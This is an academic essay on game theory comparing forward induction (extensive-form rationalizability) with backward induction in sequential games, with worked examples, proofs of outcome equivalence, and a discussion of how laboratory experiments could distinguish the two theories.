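The best argument for looking only to the future is that it can leave the players' trust in each other intact. In an earlier version of their paper, Catonini and Penta (2022) justify it by separating a player's plan from its execution. The second mover can believe that the first mover had an optimal plan, a;e, and failed to carry it out, so she doesn't have to attribute any false belief to him. Under forward induction, she must believe he was at least 60 per cent sure that she would follow d;h, a plan that no rational player would follow. If stopping paid him 5.5 instead of 4, he would have to be at least 90 per cent sure, but under extensive-form rationalizability she would still have to favour this explanation over a slip.

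The best argument for forward induction is that it uses the first mover's earlier choices as evidence, which backward induction does not. Because the strategy b;e is strictly dominated, a second mover who expects e must think that the first mover failed to carry out his plan on turn 1 but will choose carefully on turn 3. She must also give the same reply whether he turned down a payoff of 2 or 4.

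Whether she should continue after b depends on how likely she thought a deliberate b was relative to a slip. Suppose that before play she gives a small probability s to a slip, after which he would choose e, and a small probability m to a deliberate b aimed at h. After b, the probability of f is m / (m + s). She should continue if this is above one third, which requires m to be more than half of s. For example, if she gives a slip a 2 per cent chance, she should continue as long as she gives more than a 1 per cent chance to his misjudging her.

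Both theories assume that the second mover is initially certain of a, so m and s are effectively zero. Forward induction then treats a slip as negligible compared with a misjudgment, and backward induction does the reverse. Which is more realistic depends on how often people slip and how often they misjudge others.

### Could the surprise be evidence of irrationality?

After a surprising move by player 1, player 2 might also conclude that he is prone to irrational choices. Asheim and Brunnschweiler study the backward induction paradox, in which this conclusion can make the move worthwhile for him. In their example, player 1 can stop at once, for payoffs of (2, 0). If he continues, player 2 can stop, for (1, 3). If she also continues, player 1 chooses between (4, 2) and (3, 5).

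Backward induction predicts that player 1 stops at once, because player 2 would stop if he continued, expecting him to take 4 rather than 3 at the end. But if he does continue, she may suspect that he will also make the wrong choice at the end. Continuing is worth it for her if she thinks there is at least a one-third chance of this. And his first move was rational after all if he thought there was at least a one-third chance that she would continue.

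Extensive-form rationalizability rules out this result, because it predicts the backward-induction outcome in such games. Asheim and Brunnschweiler therefore propose a more permissive procedure, which removes weakly dominated strategies in the first round and only strictly dominated ones after that. Its rule against learning about one opponent from another has no effect in two-player games. In Game 2, the procedure keeps a and b;e for the first mover and c and d;g for the second. The first mover's bluff can therefore succeed. The second mover may continue because she expects f, and he may then stop with a payoff of 3. In Game 1, the procedure keeps only a for the first mover but keeps both of the second mover's replies to b.

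A defender of extensive-form rationalizability can answer that a rational player only has to choose well given his beliefs, however odd they are. The move b in Game 2 is therefore not evidence of irrationality, though it would be if stopping paid him more than 6.

This answer works if she is certain at the start that he is rational, but it is less convincing if she has even slight doubts. Asheim and Brunnschweiler cite a 1982 result by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson that cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can be rational for a while if there is some chance that one player is committed to tit-for-tat, which means copying the other's last move. In any single round of this game, each player does better by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Strong belief in rationality rules out such doubts about the other player from the start.

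### Which belief should go first?

Changing the assumed order in which players abandon their beliefs can reverse a prediction. Catonini (2017), in *Rationalizability and Epistemic Priority Orderings*, illustrates this with a game in which Ann can offer a bribe to Bob, a public officer, or do nothing. If she offers it, Bob can report her or accept. If he accepts, Ann can either carry out her plan or repent and go to a prosecutor.

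| Course of play | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ann offers, Bob reports | −2 | 0 |
| Ann offers, Bob accepts, Ann repents | −1 | −3 |
| Ann offers, Bob accepts, Ann carries out her plan | 1 | 1 |

Suppose Bob initially believes that Ann is rational and that she is sure he would report her for offering a bribe. He then expects her to do nothing. If she offers the bribe anyway, he has to give up one of these beliefs. If he still believes that she expected a report, he must think she is irrational. He may then report her for fear that she will repent. A rational Ann who anticipates this does nothing. Strong-Δ-rationalizability likewise assumes that players give up the belief that others are rational before the belief that others' expectations satisfy Δ, the restrictions on players' beliefs about how others will play.

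Under selective rationalizability, Bob keeps believing that Ann is rational. He concludes that she did not expect him to report her, so he accepts the bribe, expecting her to carry out her plan. If Ann knows that he reasons this way, she can no longer be sure that he would report her. The restriction is then incompatible with the players' reasoning, and the procedure yields no solution.

Catonini thinks the right order depends on where the belief comes from. If a firm social convention says that officers report bribes, Bob may doubt Ann's rationality before he doubts her belief in the convention. If Bob has only announced that he would report her, he may instead think she didn't take him seriously. This makes the choice of order less arbitrary, but it requires the analyst to know about the players' society as well as their payoffs.

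*On non-monotonic strategic reasoning* (Catonini, 2018) shows that the order does not affect the predicted outcomes if the only restriction is that players expect a particular path of play. In the bribe game, the restriction instead concerns what Bob would do after an offer Ann is not supposed to make. Catonini's result is less useful for Game 1, where the two theories agree on the outcome but disagree about the reply to an off-path move.

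### What if she does not know his payoffs?

To make her inference in Game 1, the second mover must also know how much the first mover values each ending. Bonanno considers it reasonable to assume that players know their own preferences, but much more demanding to assume that they know each other's, especially when the payoffs also reflect attitudes to risk.

Forward induction can also be applied when players have private information about payoffs. Battigalli and Siniscalchi's procedure for this case eliminates combinations of a strategy and a payoff type. According to *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021), a player who sees a choice that would be irrational for the payoff type she had in mind should, if possible, infer a type for which it is rational. She can therefore learn about an opponent's payoffs, as well as his beliefs, from a surprising move.

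This can change the advice. Suppose that in Game 1 the second mover thinks e might be worth 5 to the first mover instead of 3. A first mover with this payoff could rationally play b;e if he thought the chance that she would continue was at least three quarters. As with the bluff in Game 2, he would not have to expect an irrational choice from her. A first mover with the original payoffs can justify b only by expecting her to err at the end. Under the best-rationalization principle, she therefore concludes after b that he has the unusual payoff, expects e, and stops. She does so no matter how unlikely she thought that payoff was before the game, as long as she did not rule it out.

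## Why the two methods predict the same outcome but different plans

Extensive-form rationalizability and backward induction both predict that the first mover will choose a in Game 1 and Game 2, although they predict different replies to b in Game 1. Battigalli proved that in any finite perfect-information game without chance moves or relevant ties, every combination of extensive-form rationalizable strategies leads to the outcome that backward induction predicts.

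The condition on ties ensures that backward induction selects one move at every turn, because a player who knows what will follow each of her moves is then never indifferent between two of them. Battigalli states the theorem in terms of subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that form an equilibrium in the whole game and in every part of it that starts at one of the turns. Without relevant ties, the backward-induction solution is the only such equilibrium.

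Games 1 and 2 give some idea of why a different reply to b need not change the outcome. In Game 1, a first mover who expects c gets 1 from b. If he expects d;g, he can get 3 by stopping at e, which is still less than the 4 he gets from a. In Game 2, a pays him only 2, so b would be worthwhile if he expected d;g. But it would be worthwhile only as the bluff b;e, which gives the second mover a reason not to reply with d.

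### Backward induction as an order of deletion

Battigalli's own proof is hard to follow intuitively. Like an earlier argument of Reny's, it relies on properties of "fully stable sets", a concept from equilibrium theory, and Battigalli remarks in a footnote that he knows of no more intuitive proof. Heifetz and Perea (2015), in *On the outcome equivalence of backward induction and extensive form rationalizability*, gave a direct one, which also covers games where the plans differ. Perea's *Why forward induction leads to the backward induction outcome* (2018) divides a newer proof into four steps:

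1. Extensive-form rationalizability amounts to applying one deletion rule repeatedly.
2. The rule has a mild form of monotonicity.
3. Because of this, every order of deletion leads to the same set of outcomes.
4. Backward induction is one possible order.

The last two steps are easiest to check with distinguishable dominance, a rule from Chen and Micali's *The order independence of iterated dominance in extensive games* (2013). The rule compares two strategies only where they lead to different endings. Strategy t dominates strategy s if the endings differ against at least one remaining opposing strategy, and t earns more than s against every opposing strategy for which they differ. t can also be a random mixture of strategies. Chen and Micali prove that deleting every dominated strategy in every round leaves exactly the extensive-form rationalizable strategies. The rule also allows slower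 orders, in which some dominated strategies are deleted in later rounds.

One of these slower orders reproduces backward induction in Game 1:

1. Delete d;h. It differs from d;g only against b;f, where d;g earns the second mover 4 and d;h earns her 3.
2. Delete b;f. It now differs from b;e only against d;g, where b;e earns the first mover 3 and b;f earns him 1.
3. Delete d;g. It now differs from c only against b;e, where c earns her 2 and d;g earns her 1.
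4. Delete b;e, which earns him 1 against c, while a earns him 4.

The remaining strategies are a and c. Each deletion matches one step of the backward-induction argument, from the last turn to the first.

Extensive-form rationalizability deletes b;e at the start, so d;g then beats c. The backward order keeps b;e until the end, although no rational first mover would play it, and c beats d;g in step 3 only because b;e is still there. The second mover's reply to b therefore depends on whether the method deletes b;e or b;f first.

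### Why the order cannot change the ending

Suppose we have deleted b;e and d;h, leaving a and b;f for the first mover and c and d;g for the second. The rule now allows two deletions, because a dominates b;f and d;g dominates c. If we delete c first and then b;f, we end with a and d;g. If we delete b;f first, we can no longer delete c, because the game ends with a whether the second mover has chosen c or d;g, so both of her strategies survive. These two orders and the backward order leave the second mover with different strategies (d;g alone, c alone, or both), but the outcome is a in all three cases.

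Chen and Micali's general proof builds on this observation. Suppose that t dominates s, and that we delete some opposing strategy before deleting s. If s and t still lead to different endings against some of the remaining strategies, t still earns more in all those cases, so we can still delete s. Otherwise, s may survive, but it cannot lead to any ending that t does not. The same holds if we delete t first, since whatever dominated t can replace it in the comparison with s. If two orders of deletion diverge, we can therefore continue both until they leave the same strategies, apart from strategies that lead to the same endings. As the game is finite, every order must finish with the same set of endings.

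Chen and Micali show that the possible endings are the same even if the players use different orders of deletion, with each player keeping the strategies that survive her own order. In Game 1, play still ends at a if the first mover deletes as fast as possible and the second mover deletes in the backward order.

The monotonicity in Perea's second step serves a similar purpose. Strong belief is not monotonic in general, which is why c would return in round 3 of Game 1 if the second mover had to strongly believe only the latest set, {a}. But c and d;g differ only after b, and the strategies in {a} never lead to b. According to Catonini, strong belief in a smaller set of strategies still justifies fewer kinds of behavior along the paths that set produces, so extra behavior can reappear only off those paths.

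Catonini also gives an argument based on the players' incentives. Suppose a path survives one order of deletion but not another. In the order that deletes it, some player must at some stage prefer to leave the path, however she expects the others to respond. Since her departure would surprise them, they could respond with any plan that has survived so far. The part of the game after her departure then contains a set of plans that justify one another. These plans would also have survived in the order that kept the path, so she would have had the same reason to leave it there. This contradicts the assumption that the path survived in that order. The full proof works up from short subgames to longer ones.

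All elimination orders leave the same endings. In a game without relevant ties, the backward order leaves only the backward-induction ending, so extensive-form rationalizability leaves only that ending too, which is Battigalli's theorem.

The result does not depend on players maximizing expected payoffs. Qian (2016), in *Three Essays on Game Theory*, extends it to a wide class of preferences, as long as the class includes all expected-payoff preferences consistent with Bayesian updating and satisfies a weak monotonicity condition. If the class includes every preference that satisfies this condition, the elimination coincides with the backward order, so the two methods predict the same plans as well.

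### When the plans agree as well

The theorem does not cover the second mover's reply to b in Game 1, because the predicted path of play does not reach it, but it would apply if the game began with her choice between c and d and everything after it stayed the same. This truncated game has no relevant ties, so both methods predict c. In Game 1, where she knows that the first mover has turned down 4, extensive-form rationalizability predicts d instead.

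Meier and Perea (2024) hold that this kind of reversal violates a principle they call supergame monotonicity. Under this principle, a player who learns that other moves preceded the game she had in mind may refine her conclusions but should not have to overturn them completely. They propose a procedure that satisfies the principle and refines the backward-induction plans without contradicting them. Whether the reversal is a defect depends on whether his turning down the 4 should count as evidence.

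Extensive-form rationalizability can also leave more choices open off the path than backward induction does. For instance, when a pays the first mover more than 6, both replies to b survive, while backward induction still selects c.

The plans are more likely to agree when nobody moves twice. Arieli and Aumann (2015), in *The logic of backward induction*, call a perfect-information game simple if each player moves just once. They prove that an outcome of a simple game is consistent with common strong belief in rationality exactly when it is a backward-induction outcome. Their definition of rationality requires only that a player never take an action while certain that another would give a higher payoff. Dufwenberg and Van Essen (2016), in *King of the Hill*, say that one move per player is also enough to give the whole backward-induction solution, including choices off the path.

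Dufwenberg and Van Essen study a game in which players stand in a line and decide in turn whether to charge a hill. A player who charges becomes king and dethrones the previous king, if there is one. The game ends when someone stays put or everyone has had a turn. The final king gets 8, a dethroned king gets 0, and anyone who never became king gets 4.

With four players, the fourth would charge if she got the chance, since 8 is more than 4. The third would therefore stay put, which makes it safe for the second to charge, so the first stays put. Suppose the first player charges anyway. The second may not know why he did, but he has no more moves, so she only needs to predict the third player. The third would still stay put for fear of the fourth, so the second should charge, as backward induction prescribes.

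Game 1 becomes simple if four people play it, one at each turn, each with the payoffs of the player they replace. The person on turn 2 sees b, but the person who chose b will not be the one choosing between e and f. If she still believes that the person on turn 3 expects g on the last turn, she expects e and stops. Arieli and Aumann extend their theorem to games like this, in which independent agents act for the same player at different turns, so inferences from past to future moves are no longer valid.

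With three or more players, the result for plans depends on how one person's surprising move affects beliefs about the others. In Battigalli's definition, a player's hypotheses concern all her opponents together, and she abandons a hypothesis if any one opponent's move contradicts it. In the four-person version of Game 1, nobody who expects g would play b on turn 1. When the person on turn 2 sees b, she must therefore give up the joint hypothesis that the people on turns 1 and 3 both expect g. She can still hold the weaker hypothesis that they are all rational, which allows the person on turn 3 to expect h and choose f, so both c and d survive.

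Catonini mentions a stricter requirement, independent rationalization, under which a player has a separate strong belief about each opponent. With this requirement, a player who sees b doubts only the person who played it, and c is the only reply left. The outcome is a with or without the requirement. Having each person move only once is therefore not quite enough for the two methods to predict the same plans. The others must also not treat one person's odd move as evidence about everybody else.

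### What changes when there are ties

Ties can change the outcome itself. Chen and Micali give an example with the structure of Game 1, except that the second mover is indifferent between her two moves on the last turn. Game 3 is Game 1 with the same change to the payoffs, so that she gets 4 after both g and h. Game 4 differs from Game 3 only in that the first mover gets 2 after a.

| Ending | Game 3 | Game 4 |
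|---|---|---|
| a | 4, 1 | 2, 1 |
| b, c | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| b, d, e | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| b, d, f, g | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| b, d, f, h | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |

Backward induction no longer has a unique solution in these games, so any comparison depends on how we define backward induction. Ghosh and colleagues, who used games with both structures in their experiment, count a move as a backward-induction choice if it is optimal under some way of working back through the tree. Catonini, referring to Chen and Micali, gives the general rule, which starts from the end and deletes a move only if no belief about the later moves still available would make it optimal.

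In Game 3, this rule deletes nothing. On the last turn, g and h are equally good for the second mover. On turn 3, e is best for the first mover if he expects g, and f is best if he expects h. On turn 2, c is best for the second mover if she expects e, and d is best if she expects f. On turn 1, a is best for the first mover if he expects c, and b is best if he expects to reach h. Every move is therefore a backward-induction choice, and every ending is a possible outcome.

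Extensive-form rationalizability first deletes b;e, which gives the first mover at most 3, while a gives him 4. It deletes none of the second mover's strategies in this round. Even d;h survives, because h now gives her as much as g. In round 2, she strongly believes that he will play a or b;f, so if she sees b, she expects f. Continuing with d would then give her 4 and stopping with c would give her 2, so the procedure deletes c. It deletes nothing after that. The first mover may play a or b;f, depending on whether he thinks the chance of h is at least 0.6, and the second mover may play d;g or d;h.

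The path b, c is therefore no longer possible, and neither is b, d, e. Unlike in Game 1, the second mover does not have to conclude from b that the first mover made a mistake. He hopes she will choose h, and she has no reason not to. She can still believe that he is rational, that he expects her to be rational, and so on, while inferring from b that he is optimistic about the last turn.

Chen and Micali's approach explains why the tie matters. In Game 1, c survives the backward order, which deletes d;h first and then b;f. That order is unavailable in Game 3, because d;g no longer dominates d;h. The only possible first deletion is b;e, after which d;g dominates c. Every order of deletion therefore removes c, even though a;e and c;g form a subgame-perfect equilibrium of Game 3.

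Catonini proves that, even with ties, every extensive-form rationalizable outcome is also a backward-induction outcome. Ties can make the backward order of deletion stop early, but it is still the beginning of a complete order, and the remaining deletions can only remove outcomes.

### Whether b, c was ever a sensible prediction

Forward induction excludes b, c in Game 3, but this achieves less than it may seem to, because b, c is a backward-induction outcome only under a permissive definition that lets the players resolve the tie differently. The first mover plays b because he expects h on the last turn. The second mover plays c because she expects him to play e, which he would do only if he expected g.

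A subgame-perfect equilibrium does not allow this, because both players must have the same expectation about the last turn. Let p be the probability of h. On turn 3, f is worth 1 + 5p to the first mover and e is worth 3.

- If p is below 0.4, he would choose e, so she would choose c. He therefore plays a.
- If p is above 0.4, he would choose f, so she would choose d. He plays b only if 1 + 5p is at least 4, which requires p to be at least 0.6.
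- If p is exactly 0.4, e and f are both worth 3 to him, so b cannot earn him more than 3, and he plays a.

He can therefore play b in equilibrium only when p is at least 0.6, and then she continues. So b, c is not the outcome of any subgame-perfect equilibrium of Game 3, even if the players randomize. Someone who defines backward induction as subgame-perfect equilibrium would say that backward induction already excludes this outcome, without forward induction.

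Extensive-form rationalizability reaches the same conclusion about b, c without requiring the players to agree. The second mover may plan g from the start while the first mover expects h. She infers his expectation from b, so she continues and then takes g, which leaves him with 1. No subgame-perfect equilibrium without randomization has this outcome, because his forecast would be wrong. Battigalli gives another example in which equilibrium is stricter. One player is always indifferent between her moves, so extensive-form rationalizability excludes nothing, but equilibrium still excludes a combination of strategies in which the other player's choice is a poor reply to hers.

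The definition of backward induction also affects which strategies survive. Catonini and Penta's backwards rationalizability applies to whole strategies, so a single system of beliefs must justify all of the first mover's choices. It removes b;e from Game 3, because no such system could justify both giving up 4 and then settling for 3. But it keeps c, because the second mover may still expect e on the basis of a;e. The table lists the outcomes each approach allows, naming each by its last move.

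| | Game 1 | Game 3 | Game 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any way of working back, turn by turn | a | a, c, e, g, h | a, c, e, g, h |
| Backwards rationalizability | a | a, c, g, h | a, c, e, g, h |
| Subgame-perfect equilibrium, no randomizing | a | a, h | a, h |
| Extensive-form rationalizability | a | a, g, h | a, c, e, g, h |

In Game 4, the first round of extensive-form rationalizability deletes no strategies, so the procedure ends there. The first mover can justify a if he expects c, b;e if he expects d;g, and b;f if he expects d;h. The second mover can justify c if she expects e after b, and either d;g or d;h if she expects f.

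Game 4 differs from Game 3 only in the payoff the first mover gives up by playing b, and Game 2 differs from Game 1 in the same way. Without the tie, a rational first mover would not play b, so that payoff changes only the reply to b. The tie makes b a move he might rationally choose, and the payoff then affects which outcomes are possible.

The second mover's tie between g and h in Game 3 has to be exact. If h paid her slightly less than g, both methods would predict a, and if it paid her slightly more, both would predict h.

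## What a laboratory test has to hold fixed

Both methods predict the same outcome in a game without relevant ties, so an experimenter cannot tell from the outcome which one the players used. In Game 1, only the second mover's reply to b distinguishes the methods, and both rule out b for the first mover. If one first mover in twenty plays b, an experimenter needs 1,000 pairs of players to collect 50 replies.

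Asking players what they expect runs into the same difficulty. When two people move simultaneously, an experimenter can offer one of them a bet on the other's choice and infer her belief from the bet she accepts. *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games* (Siniscalchi, 2022) explains why this fails for off-path moves. Suppose the experimenter offers the second mover a bet, before play begins, that f will follow b, with the bet void if the first mover plays a. If she is certain that he will play a, she expects the bet to be void and to lose nothing by answering carelessly. If the experimenter waits for b before offering the bet, he may never get to offer it. He could sometimes force b, but the second mover can't infer what the first mover wants from a move he didn't choose.

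### Two comparisons

The table shows what the second mover should do at her first turn, according to each method, in Game 1, Game 2 and their truncated version, which begins with that turn.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Truncated game |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the first mover gave up | 4 | 2 | – |
| Backward induction | c | c | c |
| Extensive-form rationalizability | d | c | c |

An experimenter can therefore compare Game 1 with Game 2, which differs only in the foregone payoff, or with the truncated game, which omits the first move. In both comparisons, extensive-form rationalizability predicts that d is chosen more often in Game 1, and backward induction predicts no difference.

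The overall frequency of d is much less informative, because people can choose d for reasons unrelated to either method. In level-k models, for example, players at level 0 choose at random, and each higher-level player best-responds to opponents who reason one step less than she does. A level-1 second mover thinks e and f are equally likely, so she plays d in all three games. Such players would look like forward inducers in Game 1 alone.

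Changing the foregone payoff alters less than removing the first move does, since the second mover sees her opponent pass up a sure payoff in both games. Removing the first move also shortens the game, and she chooses before seeing her opponent do anything. Comparing Game 2 with the truncated game tests whether these differences affect play. Extensive-form rationalizability predicts c in both, so if people continue more often in Game 2, they are responding to the opponent's move in a way the theory does not predict.

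Ties allow the two methods to predict different outcomes, but they can also make those predictions harder to test. In Game 3, where the second mover gets 4 from both of her last moves, every ending is a backward-induction outcome under the permissive definition, so no observation could count against backward induction. In Game 4, extensive-form rationalizability allows both c and d, so any frequency of d is consistent with it. Comparing the two games therefore tests only whether people choose d in Game 3.

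### A shift that forward induction did not cause

Each comparison works only if nothing else relevant to the second mover's choice changes with the first move. In their first experiment, Ghosh and colleagues changed two payoffs at once between games. In one game, the computer opponent gave up 3 and could later stop for 2. In the other, it gave up 2 and could later stop for 3. If it continued on turn 3, it would get either 1 or 4, depending on the participant's last move.

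If the participant earns the same from both of her last moves in a pair of these games, the computer could reasonably treat those moves as equally likely. Continuing is then worth (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5 to the computer on average. In the game where stopping pays it 2, it should continue, and a participant who expects this should play d. In the game where stopping pays it 3, it should stop, and she should play c. Her choice shifts from d to c, as one might expect from forward induction, even though she has ignored what the computer gave up on turn 1.

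This effect is cardinal because it depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their ranking. If the better ending paid the computer 6 instead of 4, the average would be 3.5 and the same participant would play d in both games. One participant described almost exactly this calculation, averaging 4 and 1 and comparing the result with 2.

Removing the first move exposes the problem because it leaves the sure payoff on turn 3 unchanged. Someone who reasons only about that turn makes the same choice in the truncated game and the original. Ghosh and colleagues included truncated games in the first experiment, and this comparison led them to doubt that forward induction explained the shift.

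For their second experiment, Ghosh and colleagues kept everything after b the same, as in Games 1 and 2. On turn 3 the opponent now chooses between a sure 3 and an even chance of 1 or 6. They chose these numbers so that a mild dislike of risk would make the better choice hard to predict. An opponent who values money by its square root, for instance, would value the gamble at about 2.97. The second mover's choice is less close. With the same attitude to risk, she would value her own gamble, an even chance of 1 or 4, at 2.25, still more than the 2 she gets by stopping.

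Even with these payoffs, a second mover's choice of d cannot show what she inferred from her opponent's past move. An opponent who turns down 4 shows a greater appetite for risk than one who turns down 2, so she could expect f in Game 1 because she now thinks that he likes gambling. She would then be using his past move as evidence, as forward induction requires, but to revise her view of his preferences. Extensive-form rationalizability in its basic form assumes that she knows his preferences and revises her view of his beliefs instead.

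### When players care about more than their own payoffs

An experimenter sets the payments, but players may not value outcomes only by the money they receive. Healy (2024), in *Epistemic Experiments*, measured these values directly by asking people, for example, what chance of $20 for each player would be as good as $5 for themselves and $10 for the other person. One of his games was a centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing sum or pass. At one point a player could take $17 and leave $14 for the other. If she passed and he then took, she would get $16 and he would get $20. Someone willing to give up $1 so that the other person gains $6 should pass whatever she expects him to do. In three-turn segments of this game, more than 40 per cent of players' reported preferences gave them a dominant strategy, usually to pass.

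If some second movers care about the first mover's payoff, a high frequency of d in Game 1 would be meaningless by itself. If a second mover adds w times the first mover's payoff to her own, she prefers d even when she is sure he will choose e, provided that 1 + 3w > 2 + w, or w > 1/2. If her w is the same in every game, she continues in all of them, and comparisons between games are unaffected.

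Reciprocity is a bigger problem because it makes w depend on what the first mover has done. A second mover might care more about someone who gave up 4 than about someone who gave up 2, and not at all about an opponent who hasn't moved yet. If w is 0.6 in Game 1, 0.3 in Game 2 and 0 in the truncated game, and she always expects e, she chooses d, c and c, which is the whole pattern that extensive-form rationalizability predicts.

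Her last move can help separate the explanations. On turn 4 she prefers h, which gives him 6, if 3 + 6w is greater than 4 + w, that is, if w is above 0.2. Anyone who continued purely out of concern for him should therefore choose h, while a forward inducer who cares only about her own payoff chooses g. The check is imperfect because a concern too weak to affect her last move can still affect her first. With w at 0.2, she needs only about a 23 per cent chance of f to continue, down from one third.

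*Testing Psychological Forward Induction and the Updating of Beliefs* (Woods and Servátka, 2016) discusses guilt, a related motive. In its lost wallet game, one player can keep a sum x or give it up and let the other divide $20 between them. If the second player would feel guilty about disappointing the first, how much she returns depends on how much she thinks he expects. She infers that he expects at least x, since he would otherwise have kept it, so a larger x may lead her to return more. Guilt requires the same kind of inference as forward induction but gives her a different reason to act on it.

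Changing the foregone payoff can also change how fair the rejected ending looks. In Game 1 the first mover turns down (4, 1), and in Game 2 he turns down (2, 1), which is more equal. This difference seems to matter little, at least in the lost wallet game. *Unequal outside options in the lost wallet game*, by Servátka and Vadovič, found no significant difference in second movers' behavior between rejected splits of (10, 0) and (5, 5). Most of the studies that Woods and Servátka review also found that the size of the first mover's foregone payoff did not affect what second movers returned. These results make reciprocity less worrying as a confound, but they also raise the possibility that people pay little attention to foregone payoffs for any purpose.

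### Mistakes that look like a purpose

A second mover can also respond to the foregone payoff while treating b only as a mistake. Suppose she thinks nine first movers in ten are careful and the tenth is careless, picking either move with equal probability on every turn. Careful players expect c, so b lowers their payoff by 3 in Game 1 and by 1 in Game 2. They should slip less often when the loss is larger, so let the chance of a slip be 1 per cent in Game 1 and 5 per cent in Game 2. After slipping, they choose e.

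In Game 1, the probability that he is careful and plays b is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the probability that he is careless and plays b is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. After b, she should therefore think he is 85 per cent likely to be careless, which makes the chance of f about 42 per cent. In Game 2, the same calculation gives a 53 per cent chance that he is careless and a 26 per cent chance of f. In the truncated game, she has no evidence about him, and the chance of f is only 5 per cent. She continues only if the chance of f is more than one third, so she plays d in Game 1 and c in the other two games.

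Her answers match extensive-form rationalizability in all three games, though she never attributes an aim to the first mover. The assumption behind the example is realistic, since Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026), in *Off-Path Beliefs*, found that people who had made one mistake in a simple money choice were more likely to make another, especially when the first had been costly.

Using more than two foregone payoffs could help distinguish forward induction from an explanation based on mistakes. Under extensive-form rationalizability, her reply should switch from c to d when the foregone payoff passes 3, and neither reply is favored once it passes 6. An explanation based on mistakes predicts a more gradual change, with the evidence of the first mover's carelessness still growing past 6. But a less idealized forward inducer might also change gradually, because the more the first mover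 gives up, the surer he has to be of d;h, and she may doubt that he is so sure.

Gonçalves and colleagues avoided social motives by having participants choose only between sums of money for themselves, while other participants predicted those choices. Mistakes are easy to identify in this design because nobody has a good reason to take the smaller sum. But the person choosing has no opponent to misjudge, so the design cannot test whether observers explain a strange move by a false belief about someone else's reply.

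### Repetition and feedback

Experimenters usually want several choices from each person, because comparing one person's behavior across games is more precise than comparing groups. But two people who meet repeatedly may keep a game going to encourage cooperation later. Ghosh and colleagues therefore used a programmed opponent that did not learn from earlier games. They also varied the left and right directions in the picture of each game from round to round, so that participants would have to think about it afresh. The payoffs stayed the same, however, so this only partly disguised the repetition.

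Feedback is harder to control for. Participants in the second experiment saw how much they had won after every game. The computer always best-responded to some plan that the participant might have, and b;e is never a best response in Game 1. If the computer played b there, it therefore had to play f whenever the participant continued, which let her earn 4. In Game 2, where b;e can be a best response, the experimenters programmed the computer to choose e whenever it reached turn 3, which left her with 1. A participant who repeated whatever had paid well would learn to play d in Game 1 and c in Game 2.

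An experimenter can prevent this by withholding results until the end or by using each game only once, and Healy did both with a set of two-by-two games. People then get less practice, so some of their choices will reflect confusion about the rules. Analyzing only each person's first encounter with a game also limits the problem, but it discards most of the data.

### What a programmed opponent changes

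A programmed opponent can play b as often as the experimenter likes, which solves the problem of rare off-path moves. Participants also have less reason to be generous because a computer doesn't benefit from money, although one participant wrote that making a choice that was worse for the computer still "felt wrong". People may reason differently about a machine than about a person. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Hedden and Zhang in which everyone faced a computer but some participants believed they faced a person. The two groups made similar decisions.

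Having the computer play b often also creates a problem. In the second experiment, the computer stopped with a in only two of the eight rounds of each game, so after a few rounds participants had little reason to begin a game certain that it would play a. Extensive-form rationalizability is a theory of what people believe when a move surprises them, but b was the usual opening move in these games.

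The instructions also matter, because they told participants that the computer attributed a plan to them and played the best response to it. This rules out a slip by the computer and, in Game 1, also rules out b;e. A participant who trusts the instructions and can work through the payoffs has to conclude that f will follow. If she plays d, she shows that she can infer the computer's aim once she has been told it has one. Someone who believes in backward induction could do the same and still think that strange moves are normally slips.

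The instructions settle less in Game 2 than in Game 1, because b;e and b;f are each a best response to some belief about the participant's plan. To expect e, the participant must also believe that the computer assumes her plan is sensible, which the instructions do not state. Game 2 therefore tests a step of the reasoning that participants have to supply themselves. Telling them less about the computer would also make Game 1 a stronger test, but some might then assume that the computer moves at random.

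### Payments and questions

Small payments give people little reason to think hard. In the first experiment, each marble, the unit of payoff, was worth 4 cents. In the second, Ghosh and colleagues paid for one randomly selected game at 3.75 euros a marble. Paying for only one game also prevents earlier winnings from affecting later choices. This method works best if participants treat every game as the one that will be paid. Those who average over the roughly 40 games eligible for payment will value an extra marble in any one game at only about 9 cents.

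Belief questions can show whether a second mover who chose d expected f. They can also prompt her to think about the opponent when she otherwise wouldn't, particularly if she has to answer before choosing, as Woods and Servátka acknowledge. Experimenters can test for this by leaving the questions out for some participants. When Healy did so, behavior changed significantly in only one of eight games. Asking after the choice avoids influencing it, but people may then report whatever belief makes their choice look sensible.

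Another remedy is to ask each second mover in advance what she would do after b, so that every participant provides a reply. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) describes a survey of 29 studies that found mixed evidence on whether this changes behavior. The method also gives a second mover no incentive to state a good reply if she is certain that the first mover will choose a.

Siniscalchi proposes a mechanism for observing beliefs that ordinary play leaves hidden. Players report complete strategies and bet on one another's reports. The experimenter selects one player at random to play the game for real and carries out the others' reported strategies. The selected player has an equal chance of receiving her payoff from the game, her winnings from the bet, or a small bonus for having played consistently with her own report. Siniscalchi proves that the mechanism reveals beliefs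 even about off-path moves, under the added rationality assumption that players treat every turn as at least slightly possible. Without this assumption, a second mover who is certain that the first mover will play a would again be indifferent between her bets.

### What a result can establish

If people choose d more often in Game 1 than in Game 2, the experimenter can attribute this to forward induction only by assuming that they wanted to maximize their own payoffs, believed the same of their opponent, did not learn the answer from feedback, and took b to be deliberate rather than careless. Measuring preferences tests only some of these assumptions. Healy points out that he can test rationality only jointly with the assumptions that people maximize expected utility and care only about outcomes, not how they came about. A reciprocal second mover violates the last assumption, because how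 she values the payoffs (3, 1) at e depends on what the first mover gave up. Asking her about those payoffs alone would not reveal this.

If the frequencies are the same, the experimenter doesn't know why. Some participants may not have looked at the foregone payoff. Others may have expected f in Game 1 but disliked the risk of continuing. Still others may have reasoned correctly but stopped after two rounds. Extensive-form rationalizability selects d in Game 1 after two rounds but selects c in Game 2 only after three, so these participants may choose d in both games and look the same as level-1 players who ignored the first move.

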